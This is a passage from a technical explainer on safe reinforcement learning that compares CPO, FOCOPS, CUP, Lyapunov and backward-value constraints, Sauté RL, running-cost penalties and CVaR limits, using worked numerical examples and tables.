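Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of return and cost, the matrix $H$ describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction, and κ keeps the step inside the trust region. λ is again the penalty weight on cost, but CPO recomputes it at every update, so past budget violations don't accumulate in it as they do in PPO-Lagrangian.

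Suppose a policy has a single weight. Raising the weight increases the return but adds cost at a rate of 50 per unit, and the trust region lets the weight move by at most 0.1. With a budget of 25, the step depends on both the trust region and the current cost.

| Current cost | Change that would give a cost of 25 | CPO's step | Estimated new cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 20 |
| 22 | +0.06 | +0.06 | 25 |
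| 28 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 25 |
| 40 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 35 |

At a cost of 15, only the trust region limits the step, and at 22 the budget does. At 28 the policy is over budget, but one step can bring it back. At 40 no step inside the trust region is large enough, so CPO switches to a recovery step,

$$\theta_{new}=\theta-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{T}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b,$$

which ignores the return and lowers the cost as far as the trust region allows. Because the straight-line and quadratic approximations are imperfect, CPO also checks each ordinary step against the sampled data and shortens it until the estimates meet both limits.

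### How much the guarantee allows

If an update solves the constrained problem exactly, Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi')\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and $\epsilon_C$ = 0.1, the second term is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. A policy with a budget of 25 could then have a cost of up to 165. But at a cost of 1 per unsafe step the discounted total can't exceed 100, so in this case the guarantee rules nothing out.

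Most of the 140 comes from dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$. At γ = 0.9, the same δ and $\epsilon_C$ allow an overshoot of only 1.3. At γ = 0.99, getting the overshoot down to 1 would take a δ about 20,000 times smaller if $\epsilon_C$ stayed the same. But $\epsilon_C$ also shrinks as the two policies get closer, so δ would need to shrink somewhat less than that.

One version of the update provably stays within budget by adding to the estimated cost a margin that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. Achiam and colleagues didn't use it because, at discount factors close to 1, the margin is so large that the policy may hardly move.

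The bound describes the worst case, and CPO did much better in experiments. It kept the cost close to the limit in tasks where simulated robots had to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone narrower than the circle, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. On the circle task with a four-legged robot, a price-based method with the same trust region roughly met the constraint until about update 350. The robot then learned to run properly, and its cost rose faster than the price could adjust. Fixed penalties did worse on this task. A penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

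In most of these tests, Achiam and colleagues applied the budget to the cost plus a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This created a safety margin that made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation errors. Without the margin, CPO was still close to the limit.

### Replacing the second-order step

The matrix $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, so a network with 5,000 weights needs 25 million entries. CPO relies on an approximation instead of inverting $H$ directly. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) list this approximation as one of three sources of error in CPO, along with the limited sample of trajectories and the simplified return, cost and KL functions. They argue that these errors often put the policy over budget, and that the extra recovery steps waste data and don't always work.

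Their method, FOCOPS, avoids both the matrix and the simplified functions. It first ignores the network and asks which action probabilities would be best in each state. If the current policy is within budget, the answer to CPO's problem has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{A^R(s,a)-\lambda A^C(s,a)}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the old policy cuts across a hazard half the time, and the shortcut has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. (The detour then has −2 and −3.) With κ = 2 and a price of 0.5, the probability of the shortcut rises from 50% to 62%. At a price of 0.8 it falls to 40%. A larger κ keeps the new probabilities closer to the old ones.

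A network usually can't reproduce $\pi^*$ exactly, so FOCOPS adjusts the network's weights to reduce the KL divergence between its policy and $\pi^*$. This needs only ordinary gradients, as in PPO. FOCOPS leaves out states where the new policy has already moved more than δ from the old one.

The best values of λ and κ depend on $Z(s)$, which involves every possible action and is impractical to compute in large problems. Zhang and colleagues fix κ by trial and raise or lower λ according to how far the latest cost is above or below the budget, much as PPO-Lagrangian does. FOCOPS therefore removes CPO's matrix but brings back a multiplier that carries over from one update to the next. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* extends CPO's worst-case bound to $\pi^*$, but the bound holds only approximately for the network, which approximates $\pi^*$. *CSPO* (2026) also classes FOCOPS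 as a first-order method that updates a policy and a multiplier together.

CUP, short for constrained update projection, uses the projection to enforce the budget. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, first update the policy for reward alone, with a penalty for moving too far. They then look for the closest policy to the result that satisfies

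$$\hat{J}_C(\pi')+\beta\sqrt{\bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')}\le d.$$

If the reward step takes the estimated cost from 22 to 30, the projection brings the estimate plus the β term back to 25 while changing the policy as little as possible. An earlier method, PCPO, had the same two stages but used second-order approximations for them. CUP solves the projection with ordinary gradient steps and a penalty weight that rises while the estimate plus the β term exceeds the budget.

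CUP's analysis also covers generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which most implementations use to estimate advantages. GAE blends estimates that look different numbers of steps ahead, which makes the result less noisy but slightly biased. Yang and colleagues say theirs is the first rigorous analysis to include GAE. CPO's bound is a special case of CUP's.

CUP's guarantee on cost is hard to use. With GAE, the bound includes a factor that grows with the number of states, so it is infinite for a robot with continuous sensor readings. The allowed overshoot also falls to zero as β, the weight of the safety margin, falls to zero. That is odd, because without the margin CUP's constraint is essentially CPO's, which can overshoot. The experimental evidence is better. In Yang and colleagues' own tests on five locomotion tasks, CUP's average cost ended within the limit on all five, and CPO's did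 on two.

### A limit in every state

CPO, FOCOPS and CUP all constrain an average over states, so the narrow gap in the earlier example could pass the test. A separate limit in each state would catch it. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) sets such limits with Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable.

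In this setting, a Lyapunov function $L(s)$ works like a cost allowance for each state. The allowance at the start must be no more than the budget, so $L(s_0)\le d$. In every state, the current cost and the discounted average allowance of the next state must fit within the current allowance:

$$c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[L(s')\mid s\big]\le L(s).$$

Applying this condition step after step shows that the expected total cost from the start is at most $L(s_0)$, so any policy that meets the condition everywhere is within budget.

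The allowances have to leave some room for a better policy. Chow and colleagues start from a policy that is already within budget and set each state's allowance to that policy's expected remaining cost plus some of the unspent budget. In their practical version, the extra amount per step is the same everywhere, and the condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[A^C(s,a)\big]\le(1-\gamma)\big(d-J_C(\pi)\big)\quad\text{in every state } s.$$

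With a cost of 22, a budget of 25 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.03. The exact formula behind CPO shows that this limit keeps the new policy within budget. The policy's average cost advantage is at most 0.03 however often it visits each state, so its cost rises by at most 100 × 0.03 = 3. The policy with a cost advantage of 1 in the gap would exceed the limit.

The condition is stricter than the budget requires. Once the cost reaches 25, the limit is zero, and the new policy can't increase the expected cost in any state, even if it would lower the cost by more in other states. For example, a new policy with a cost advantage of +0.1 in half of the states it visits and −0.2 in the other half would lower the total cost by 5 but still violate the condition.

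A robot with continuous sensors has infinitely many states, so Chow and colleagues propose two ways to apply the condition. One constrains the weights and averages the limits over sampled states. With the constant allowance, this gives CPO's constraint, and they show that CPO without its line search is a special case of this method.

The other is to add a final layer to the policy network that corrects each action. The layer approximates the cost advantage as a linear function of the action and changes the action just enough to meet the limit. Suppose that in some state the current policy drives at a speed of 0.5, each extra unit of speed adds 0.2 to the cost advantage, and the limit is 0.03. The highest allowed speed is then 0.65, so if the network outputs 0.9, the layer reduces it to 0.65. In many of the tests, this version learned faster and had fewer violations than the one that constrained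 the weights.

Both versions can also learn from data that older policies collected, which CPO can't easily do. In most of Chow and colleagues' experiments, the versions that reused old data learned faster but controlled the cost less tightly.

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, also take into account the cost that the agent has already built up. Their backward value function $B(s)$ is the expected cost so far, given that the agent is now in state $s$. A network can learn it from ordinary trajectories in much the same way as a cost critic learns the cost still to come. The condition is

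$$B(s)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[Q^C(s,a)\big]-c(s)\le d\quad\text{in every state } s,$$

where $Q^C(s,a)$ is the expected cost from now on. Both $B$ and $Q^C$ include the current step, so the formula subtracts its cost once. If the expected cost so far is 12, the expected cost from now on is 11 and the current step costs 1, the total is 22 and the action is acceptable under a budget of 25.

The theorem behind the method requires very small updates. For an episode of $T$ steps with a highest possible cost of $c_{top}$ per step, the action probabilities in any state may change by at most

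$$\frac{d-J_C(\pi)}{2\,c_{top}\,T^2}.$$

Satija and colleagues tested the method in a grid world with up to 200 steps, a cost of 10 for each pit and a budget of 20. Even if the current policy's expected episode cost were zero, the formula would allow a change of only 0.0025 percentage points per update. PPO's usual clipping range allows changes thousands of times larger.

Satija and colleagues also acknowledge that their condition is generally stricter than the original budget, so the final policy may earn less reward than the best feasible one, and they don't know how much less. Their theory assumes that the agent's state visits have settled into a stable pattern, which they concede doesn't match how they run the algorithm.

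### When the estimates are wrong

Jiang and colleagues argue that such limits can be too aggressive or too conservative because they depend on estimates of future or past cost. Suppose the budget is 25 and a robot reaches a junction with an average cost so far of 12. It must commit to one route, and the algorithm removes any route whose estimated total cost is over budget. Satija and colleagues use a similar rule for policies that don't randomise. The table shows how an error of 5 in the cost critic affects one of the routes, a shortcut.

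| True cost of the shortcut | Critic's estimate | Estimated total | Shortcut allowed? | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 22 | yes | 22 |
| 10 | 15 | 27 | no | 22 |
| 16 | 11 | 23 | yes | 28 |

The robot takes an unnecessary detour if the critic overestimates the cost and goes over budget if the critic underestimates it. Small errors matter too. If the Lyapunov limit is 0.03 and the critic estimates a cost advantage of 0.02 in every state when the true value is 0.05, the update looks safe but raises the expected cost from 22 to 27.

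Even with perfect estimates, the rule can be wrong for individual trajectories, because the past cost is also an average. Suppose half of the trajectories reach the junction with a cost of 2 and the other half with 22. The backward value is 12 for all of them. If the shortcut costs 10, the estimated total is 22 and the rule allows it. The average is then within budget, but only half of the trajectories end at 12, and the other half overspend by ending at 32. If the shortcut costs 15, the estimated total is 27 and the rule removes it for all trajectories, including those that would have ended at 17.

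Jiang and colleagues tested both methods in an 8-by-8 grid world, where the short route to the goal was costly and the safe route was long. Each pit cost between 1 and 1.5, and the budget was 2. The Lyapunov method earned the highest return of the constrained methods, but its cost was more than three times the budget. The backward-value method was the slowest to converge and also exceeded the budget.

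These results come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and they are averages over only five runs. In Satija and colleagues' larger grid world, with 20 runs, the backward-value method kept to the limit better than the Lyapunov method but earned less reward. One of Jiang and colleagues' own algorithms uses the exact cost so far but still relies on a critic to estimate future cost, so it removes the error in the past cost but not in the future cost.

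The main argument for local limits is that they control cost during training. The Lyapunov and backward-value methods keep every policy they produce within budget if the starting policy is within budget, the estimates are exact, and the updates meet the conditions of the theorems. Lagrangian methods usually guarantee this only for the final policy.

Chow and colleagues cared about intermediate policies because robots often use them to gather more training data. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal while limiting the total impact energy of its collisions. The Lyapunov methods reached the goal within the limit more often than the Lagrangian method, but every algorithm ended with an average cost above the limit. Chow and colleagues blame approximation errors, randomness and a limit that may have been too strict. They also ran one of the trained policies on a real robot in an office.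 It drove a total of 500 metres, avoided obstacles and people, and sometimes stopped when it couldn't find a clear path. They didn't compare it with another method there, so the test doesn't show how much the Lyapunov limit contributed.

The guarantees also don't provide a way to find a first policy that is within budget. Satija and colleagues started from random policies, so the agent sometimes exceeded the limit early in training and needed recovery updates that only reduced cost. They point out that an agent can't be completely safe without some prior knowledge, because it has to explore to learn what is costly. When they combined their method with PPO on a task where a robot runs in a circle, some runs ended in a good policy within the limit, while others went over budget and never recovered.

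## What changes when the agent can see how much it has already spent?

The robot reaches the junction with an accumulated cost of 2 in half of its trajectories and 22 in the other half. The shortcut adds a cost of 10, and the budget is 25. A policy that sees only the current state has to take the shortcut with the same probability in both cases, so it can keep every trajectory within the budget only by never taking it, however accurate the cost critic is. A policy that also sees the running cost can take the shortcut when that cost is 2. If the shortcut adds 6 to the return, this policy can collect the 6 in half of its trajectories.

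Likewise, to go left exactly five times in the left-or-right example, the agent has to keep count of its lefts. It doesn't need this extra information under an average budget, because in a discounted CMDP a policy that sees only the current state can be optimal.

### Adding the running cost to the state

The usual remedy is state augmentation, which adds the missing information to the agent's input. If $u_t$ is the cost that the trajectory has built up before step $t$, the new state is the pair $(s_t,u_t)$, with

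$$u_0=0,\qquad u_{t+1}=u_t+c_t .$$

Whether an action is safe now depends only on the current pair, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply again. The remaining budget $z_t$ works equally well. It starts at $d$, and with a discounted cost it changes by

$$z_{t+1}=(z_t-c_t)/\gamma .$$

With a budget of 25, γ = 0.99 and a first step that costs 1, the remaining budget is 24/0.99, or about 24.2. We divide by γ because later costs count for less, so the same budget covers slightly more of them.

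An agent that can see its running cost learns to limit it only if the reward also depends on that cost. The main methods differ in how they make the reward depend on it.

### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the agent its remaining budget and replace the reward with

$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t\ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } z_t<0.\end{cases}$$

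The name comes from "safety augmented". The agent earns the ordinary reward while it is within budget. Once it has overspent, it receives −n at every step until the episode ends, because costs can't be negative, so the budget never recovers.

If n is infinite, any policy with a finite expected return must keep practically every trajectory within budget. The best such policy is therefore also the best under the strictest of the four readings. Learning algorithms can't handle infinite penalties, so the practical version uses a finite n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best policy for any finite n needs only $s$ and $z$ as inputs, and that its value approaches that of the infinite version as n grows. They assume bounded rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the state and action.

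A finite n doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within budget, since a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. The total penalty is also smaller for late violations. Without discounting, it is about 900n if the agent overspends with 900 steps left, but only about 10n with ten steps left. The penalty also doesn't depend on the size of the overspend, so an agent that is already over budget has no reason to limit further spending.

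Sauté RL changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Sootla and colleagues applied it to PPO, its predecessor TRPO, SAC (soft actor-critic, which can reuse old data), and two methods that learn a model of the environment. They trained each version five times and tested each policy on 100 trajectories. On a task where the agent swings up a pendulum with a budget of 30, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC never went over budget in testing, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions sometimes did. A method with a true violation rate of about 0.6% could still complete 500 trajectories without a violation, so the test can't confirm safety "with probability one".

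On a double pendulum with a budget of 40, CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO met the budget only on average. Their trajectory costs varied widely because they favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The Sauté version had the best overall result.

The Safety Gym results were more mixed. A few Sauté trajectories exceeded the budget of 20, though far fewer than under CPO or Lagrangian TRPO. Most Sauté trajectories earned as much as those of Lagrangian TRPO, but a few earned so little that Sauté's average return was lower.

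Sootla and colleagues also removed each part of the method in turn. Without the changed reward, the agent behaved like unconstrained TRPO. When the state left out the remaining budget, the double-pendulum agent left much of its budget unused and did the task worse. Leaving it out made little difference on the single pendulum, because every test started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget at any given step was similar across tests.

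Because the budget is the starting value of $z$, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained at a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few trajectories exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept costs within the limit more reliably.

Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of violations on the double pendulum, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some back. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary cost of a step in that task lies between 0 and 1. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent violations during training.

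### Charging a violating trajectory for its whole cost

Jiang and colleagues also add the running cost to the state, but their penalty depends on how much the trajectory costs. Their reward has three cases:

$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } u_t+c_t\le d,\\ r_t-\lambda(u_t+c_t)/\gamma^t & \text{if } u_t\le d<u_t+c_t,\\ r_t-\lambda c_t/\gamma^t & \text{if } u_t>d.\end{cases}$$

The first case covers steps that leave the trajectory within budget. The second applies once, at the step that breaks the budget, and its penalty covers the trajectory's entire cost so far. After that, the penalty at each step covers only that step's cost. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent spends 30 steps in hazards, each with a cost of 1. The first 25 incur no penalty, the 26th incurs a penalty of 26λ, and the last four incur λ each. The total is 30λ, which is λ times the whole trajectory cost.

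The new objective is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{C(\tau)>d\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{C(\tau)>d\}$ is 1 for a trajectory over budget and 0 otherwise. Policy A from the first section always costs 20, so it pays nothing. Policy B costs 110 in a tenth of its trajectories, so it pays 0.1 × 110λ = 11λ. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier can't separate them, because both have an average cost of 20.

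Dividing by $\gamma^t$ cancels the discounting, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. This can make the penalties enormous. At γ = 0.99, the factor is about 150 at step 500 and 23,000 at the end of a 1,000-step episode, which could cause the kind of numerical problems that Sootla and colleagues found with a large n. The reward also depends on the step number, so strictly speaking the agent needs to observe that too.

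### What each value of λ guarantees

At λ = 0 the penalty disappears and the agent solves the unconstrained problem. At λ = ∞ any violation carries an infinite penalty, so the agent chooses the best policy among those that keep every trajectory within budget, if any exist.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that a finite λ can be enough for the average budget. Let $R_{free}$ be the best return without any constraint and $R_{strict}$ the best return with every trajectory within budget. Let $M$ be the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{C(\tau)\le d\}]$ that any policy can reach, which is the most that trajectories within budget can contribute to the average cost. The best policy for the penalised problem then has an average cost of at most $d$ if

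$$\lambda\ge\frac{R_{free}-R_{strict}}{d-M}.$$

The strict policy incurs no penalty, so the best penalised policy must score at least $R_{strict}$ after the penalty. Its return before the penalty is at most $R_{free}$, so its penalty is at most $R_{free}-R_{strict}$. Dividing by λ shows that its violating trajectories add at most $d-M$ to the average cost. The other trajectories add at most $M$, so the average cost is at most $d$.

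In the safe-or-risky example, where the budget is 20, $R_{free}$ is 10 and $R_{strict}$ is 1. The only trajectory within budget costs nothing, so $M=0$ and the bound is λ ≥ 9/20 = 0.45. If the agent takes the risk with probability $p$, the penalised objective is

$$1+9p-40\lambda p=1+p\,(9-40\lambda).$$

At λ = 0.45 this equals $1-9p$, so the agent never takes the risk and earns 1, although an average budget of 20 would allow it to earn 5.5. The theorem guarantees that the policy is feasible, but not that it is the best one. No other λ makes the 50:50 policy uniquely optimal either. As with an ordinary cost penalty, the agent always takes the risk when λ is below 0.225 and never does when λ is above it.

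The bound can also be infinite. In Safety Gym with a budget of 25, a robot that can count its hazard steps might spend exactly 25 steps of every episode in a hazard. Then $M=25$ and the denominator is zero, so the theorem gives no finite λ.

For a chance constraint, a sufficient value is

$$\lambda\ge\frac{R_{free}-R_{strict}}{\delta d},$$

since each violating trajectory costs more than $d$. In the safe-or-risky example, allowing a violation in one trajectory in ten gives λ ≥ 4.5, which is 20 times the value at which the agent stops taking the risk. It again earns 1, while the best policy under this chance constraint takes the risk a tenth of the time and earns 1.9.

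Two variants of the penalty are more closely linked to particular constraints. The first gives every violating trajectory the same penalty, whatever its cost. The resulting policy is optimal for a chance constraint whose permitted probability equals the policy's own probability of violation. However, the designer can't always find a λ that produces a chosen probability. In the safe-or-risky example, no λ singles out the policy that takes the risk a tenth of the time.

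The second variant applies a penalty of λ times the excess over the budget, so a trajectory with a cost of 30 receives a penalty of 5λ. This penalty has the same kind of link to a limit on the expected excess, $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+]\le\beta$. Jiang and colleagues call this limit a CVaR constraint, though it differs from CVaR proper.

### Is it better than an ordinary price?

In the 2024 published version of *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues argue that their penalty tends to give a lower cost than a Lagrange multiplier of the same size. They prove the narrower result that, for a given λ, their policy has at least as much cost in trajectories within budget as the Lagrangian policy, and that it violates the constraint no more often if both methods penalise the probability of a violation.

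The broader claim doesn't always hold. Suppose the budget is 20 and the agent can choose between a trajectory with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, and another with a reward of 1.1 and a cost of 20. With an ordinary linear penalty and λ = 0.1, the first scores higher. The new penalty is zero for both, so the agent picks the second and the average cost rises from 0 to 20.

The paper's example has three routes and a budget of 4. Two routes have a return of 8 and a cost of 5, and the third has a return of 3 and a cost of 3. The agent must take each route with a probability of at least 10%. An ordinary cost penalty has to reach 2.6 before the agent prefers the third route, because it applies to that route too. The new penalty needs to reach only 1.1. Both methods then produce the same policy, with an average return of 4 and an average cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8). This policy is more cautious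 than the budget requires, since taking the over-budget routes half the time would give an average cost of 4 and an average return of 5.5.

The paper also compares this return of 4 with a return of 3 for Sauté RL's hard limit, but the hard-limit agent didn't have to give each route a 10% probability. Without that rule, an agent with the new penalty at λ = 1.1 would also take the third route every time and earn 3.

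### Safe DQN and Safe SAC

Jiang and colleagues built two algorithms that use the penalty. One of them, Safe DQN, extends the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action in a short list and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Safe DQN receives the running cost as an extra input and learns from the penalised reward.

Safe SAC does the same with soft actor-critic, and also allows only actions that keep the exact cost so far plus the estimated future cost within budget. It trains two cost critics and uses the higher estimate, so that it is less likely to underestimate the future cost.

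Both algorithms start with a fairly high λ and check the recent episodes at regular intervals. If even the highest-cost episode stayed under budget, they multiply λ by 0.95, down to a fixed minimum. In the grid world and a highway simulation, Safe SAC started λ at 2 and had a minimum of 0.1. λ never rises again, so the algorithms can't correct a starting value that is too low. The rule also uses the highest cost rather than the average, which makes the agent more cautious than a budget on average cost requires.

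| Task | Budget | Safe DQN | Safe SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with 18 pits | 2 | within budget, high return | similar, but faster to learn |
| Crossing a square with a puddle | 8 | within budget, but never reached the goal | best return and cost of the methods tested |
| Highway driving | 8 | slow to learn | high return within budget |
| Merging into traffic | not stated | failed the task | higher return and lower cost than the backward-value method |
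| Safety Gymnasium, two robots | 15 | not tested | highest return within budget |

In the grid world, the agent received a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each step, and one move in twenty was random. Both algorithms were within the average budget after 1,000 of the 25,000 training episodes. The puddle task had a cost of 1 for each step in the puddle, and the highway task limited the time the car spent speeding in the right-hand lane. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks, CPO got about as much reward as Safe SAC but went over budget. CUP and FOCOPS stayed within budget but got less reward.

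These results are averages over five runs, and most appear only as graphs. The paper doesn't compare the algorithms with PPO-Lagrangian or Sauté RL, which would have been the most informative baselines. It reports average costs but not how many individual trajectories went over budget, although controlling individual trajectories is the main reason to track the running cost. It also includes no experiment with a chance constraint.

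For the expected-excess penalty, Safe SAC did slightly better than WCSAC, a method designed for CVaR, on the merging task and about the same in Safety Gym. But Jiang and colleagues ran WCSAC in a nearly risk-neutral setting in Safety Gym, so that comparison provides little evidence about the worst trajectories.

The grid world agent needed both the running cost and the penalty to do well. On the highway, the running cost and the action filter were enough for safety, but the agent was too cautious without the penalty. The best λ varied between tasks. Fixed values of 1, 5 and 10 all worked in the grid world, but only 1 worked on the highway. With larger values, the highway agent behaved almost as if no trajectory could go over budget. Jiang and colleagues list the need to tune λ as a limitation.

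### The cost of a larger state

Adding the running cost to the state gives the agent more to learn. With unit costs and a budget of 25, it has to distinguish 27 values, 0 through 25 and "over budget". A 64-cell grid then has 1,728 states, and a second cost of the same kind raises that to 46,656. Jiang and colleagues blame the larger state space for Safe DQN's failure to merge. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each state, but it still needs experience at many different running costs.

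Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, point out that the agent doesn't have to learn how the extra number changes if it knows the cost function. A visit to a cell at one running cost therefore also provides information about movement from that cell at every other running cost. Their method is for agents that run continuously, without episodes, and have to keep a long-run average within a limit. The state includes the total overspend so far, $z$, which can fall again if the agent later spends less than the limit allows. The reward becomes

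$$\tilde r=r+\Phi(z)-\Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the overspend after the step. The function Φ is zero when $z$ is negative, curves upwards at first and then becomes a straight line. With a final slope of 2 that starts at $z=10$, the first unit of overspend costs 0.1, the tenth costs 1.9, and every later unit costs 2. The agent gets the same amounts back when it reduces the overspend. This works much like a Lagrange multiplier that rises with the overspend, but the reward function itself stays fixed, and no single step can incur a huge penalty.

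Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total overspend after $T$ steps grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. A run 100 times longer may overspend about ten times as much, or about a tenth as much per step. The shortfall in reward grows at the same rate. They believe their algorithm is the first computationally efficient one to achieve this for the broad class of problems they study. The proof requires a finite number of states and known reward and cost functions. Doubling $T$ multiplies the computation by almost six. In a small test of 32,000 steps, the algorithm overspent less and had a smaller reward shortfall than an earlier price-based method.

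Simmer, a follow-up to Sauté RL, varies the budget during training, and Yu and colleagues report that this made exploration safer in experiments. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) works out which combinations of state and remaining budget still allow the agent to finish within the limit, and applies this to learning from recorded data. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) studies agents that read text, where the budget can be a number of steps, tokens or calls to outside software. At each turn, the agent's input includes both the initial and the remaining budget. The reward during training depends on the fraction of the initial budget that the agent has spent, so the same agent can work with different budgets later.

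## How can the worst trajectories be limited as well as the average?

A CVaR constraint lets the designer choose how bad the worst trajectories may be, whereas a penalty on trajectories that exceed the budget only discourages them. Policy B, for example, violates this constraint at α = 0.1 and a budget of 25, because each trajectory in its worst tenth has a cost of 110. To enforce the constraint, an algorithm has to estimate and reduce CVaR, which depends on only a few of the trajectories it collects.

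### Learning a cut-off along with the policy

By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR is the lowest value over all cut-offs ν of

$$H(\nu)=\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big].$$

At α = 0.1, policies A and B give these values of $H$:

| Cut-off ν | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 |
| 20 | 20 | 110 |
| 60 | 60 | 110 |

The minimum is 20 for A and 110 for B. $H$ overestimates the CVaR when the cut-off is poor, but never underestimates it. So the policy meets the constraint if $H(\nu)\le d$ for at least one cut-off, and an algorithm can search for the policy and the cut-off together. For a fixed cut-off, $H$ is an ordinary average over trajectories, so the usual sampling methods apply.

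In their work on percentile risk, Chow and colleagues built a Lagrangian algorithm on this formula. Written with a return to maximise, their Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\nu,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]-\lambda\big(H(\nu)-d\big).$$

One round of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. The current policy runs for $N$ trajectories.
2. The cut-off rises if more than a fraction α of them cost at least ν, and it falls if fewer do.
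3. Each trajectory gets the score $R(\tau)-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(C(\tau)-\nu)^+$, and a policy gradient step makes the actions in high-scoring trajectories more likely.
4. The price λ rises if the estimate of $H(\nu)$ is above the budget and falls if it is below.

Suppose the current policy is B and the cut-off is 25. A tenth of the trajectories exceed the cut-off, so the cut-off stays at 25. The estimated CVaR is 110, so λ rises by 85 times its step size. In PPO-Lagrangian, λ would fall because B's average cost of 20 is under budget. At λ = 0.01, the penalty subtracts 0.01 × 85/0.1 = 8.5 from the score of each costly trajectory and nothing from the others.

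The cut-off has to adapt fastest and λ slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that the algorithm then converges, with probability one, to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, a maximum trajectory length, and at least one policy that strictly satisfies the constraint.

The best policy may depend on the cost so far, as at the junction with the costly shortcut. Earlier work that Chow and colleagues cite shows that the policy needs only the step number, the current state and the accumulated cost. Their actor-critic algorithms therefore add a number to the state that starts at ν and shrinks as costs build up, much like the remaining budget in Sauté RL. If the number is negative when the trajectory ends, the agent receives a penalty of λ/α for each unit below zero. This lets the algorithms update the policy after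 every step, whereas the trajectory-based version can update it only after complete trajectories and has noisier gradients. Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing online adverts, not on robots.

### Why a small α needs so much data

Only trajectories with costs above the cut-off affect the penalty. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30 episodes for PPO-Lagrangian. With α = 0.1, three episodes in a batch of that size are above the cut-off, and the simplest estimate of CVaR is their average cost.

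For policy B, about 4% of such batches contain no costly trajectory and give an estimate of 10. Another 14% contain one and give 43, and 23% contain two and give 77. Only the remaining 59% give the correct value of 110. The average estimate is 89, so small batches make the policy look safer than it is.

Smaller values of α make this worse. At α = 0.01, about three-quarters of batches contain no trajectory from the worst 1%, and when one does appear, the formula multiplies its excess by 100. An algorithm may go many rounds with almost no information about the tail and then make a large correction because of a single trajectory.

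### The Gaussian shortcut

One way round the shortage is to estimate the tail from the mean and the variance, which every trajectory helps to determine. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, gave SAC a cost critic that estimates both. The name is short for worst-case soft actor-critic. If trajectory costs follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\text{mean}+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\times\text{standard deviation}.$$

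Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point with a fraction α of the area under the curve to its left. The multiplier on the standard deviation is 0 at α = 1, 0.80 at α = 0.5, 1.755 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. With α = 1, the formula gives the average, and WCSAC becomes an ordinary Lagrangian method. With a smaller α, the algorithm raises λ when the estimated CVaR is over budget, even if the average is not.

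Real trajectory costs need not follow a bell curve. The table compares the estimate with the true value at α = 0.1 for policy B and two other policies.

| Trajectory costs | Mean | Standard deviation | Gaussian estimate | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 90% of trajectories, 110 in 10% (policy B) | 20 | 30 | 73 | 110 |
| 0 in 90%, 35 in 10% | 3.5 | 10.5 | 22 | 35 |
| 0 in 99%, 200 in 1% | 2 | 19.9 | 37 | 20 |

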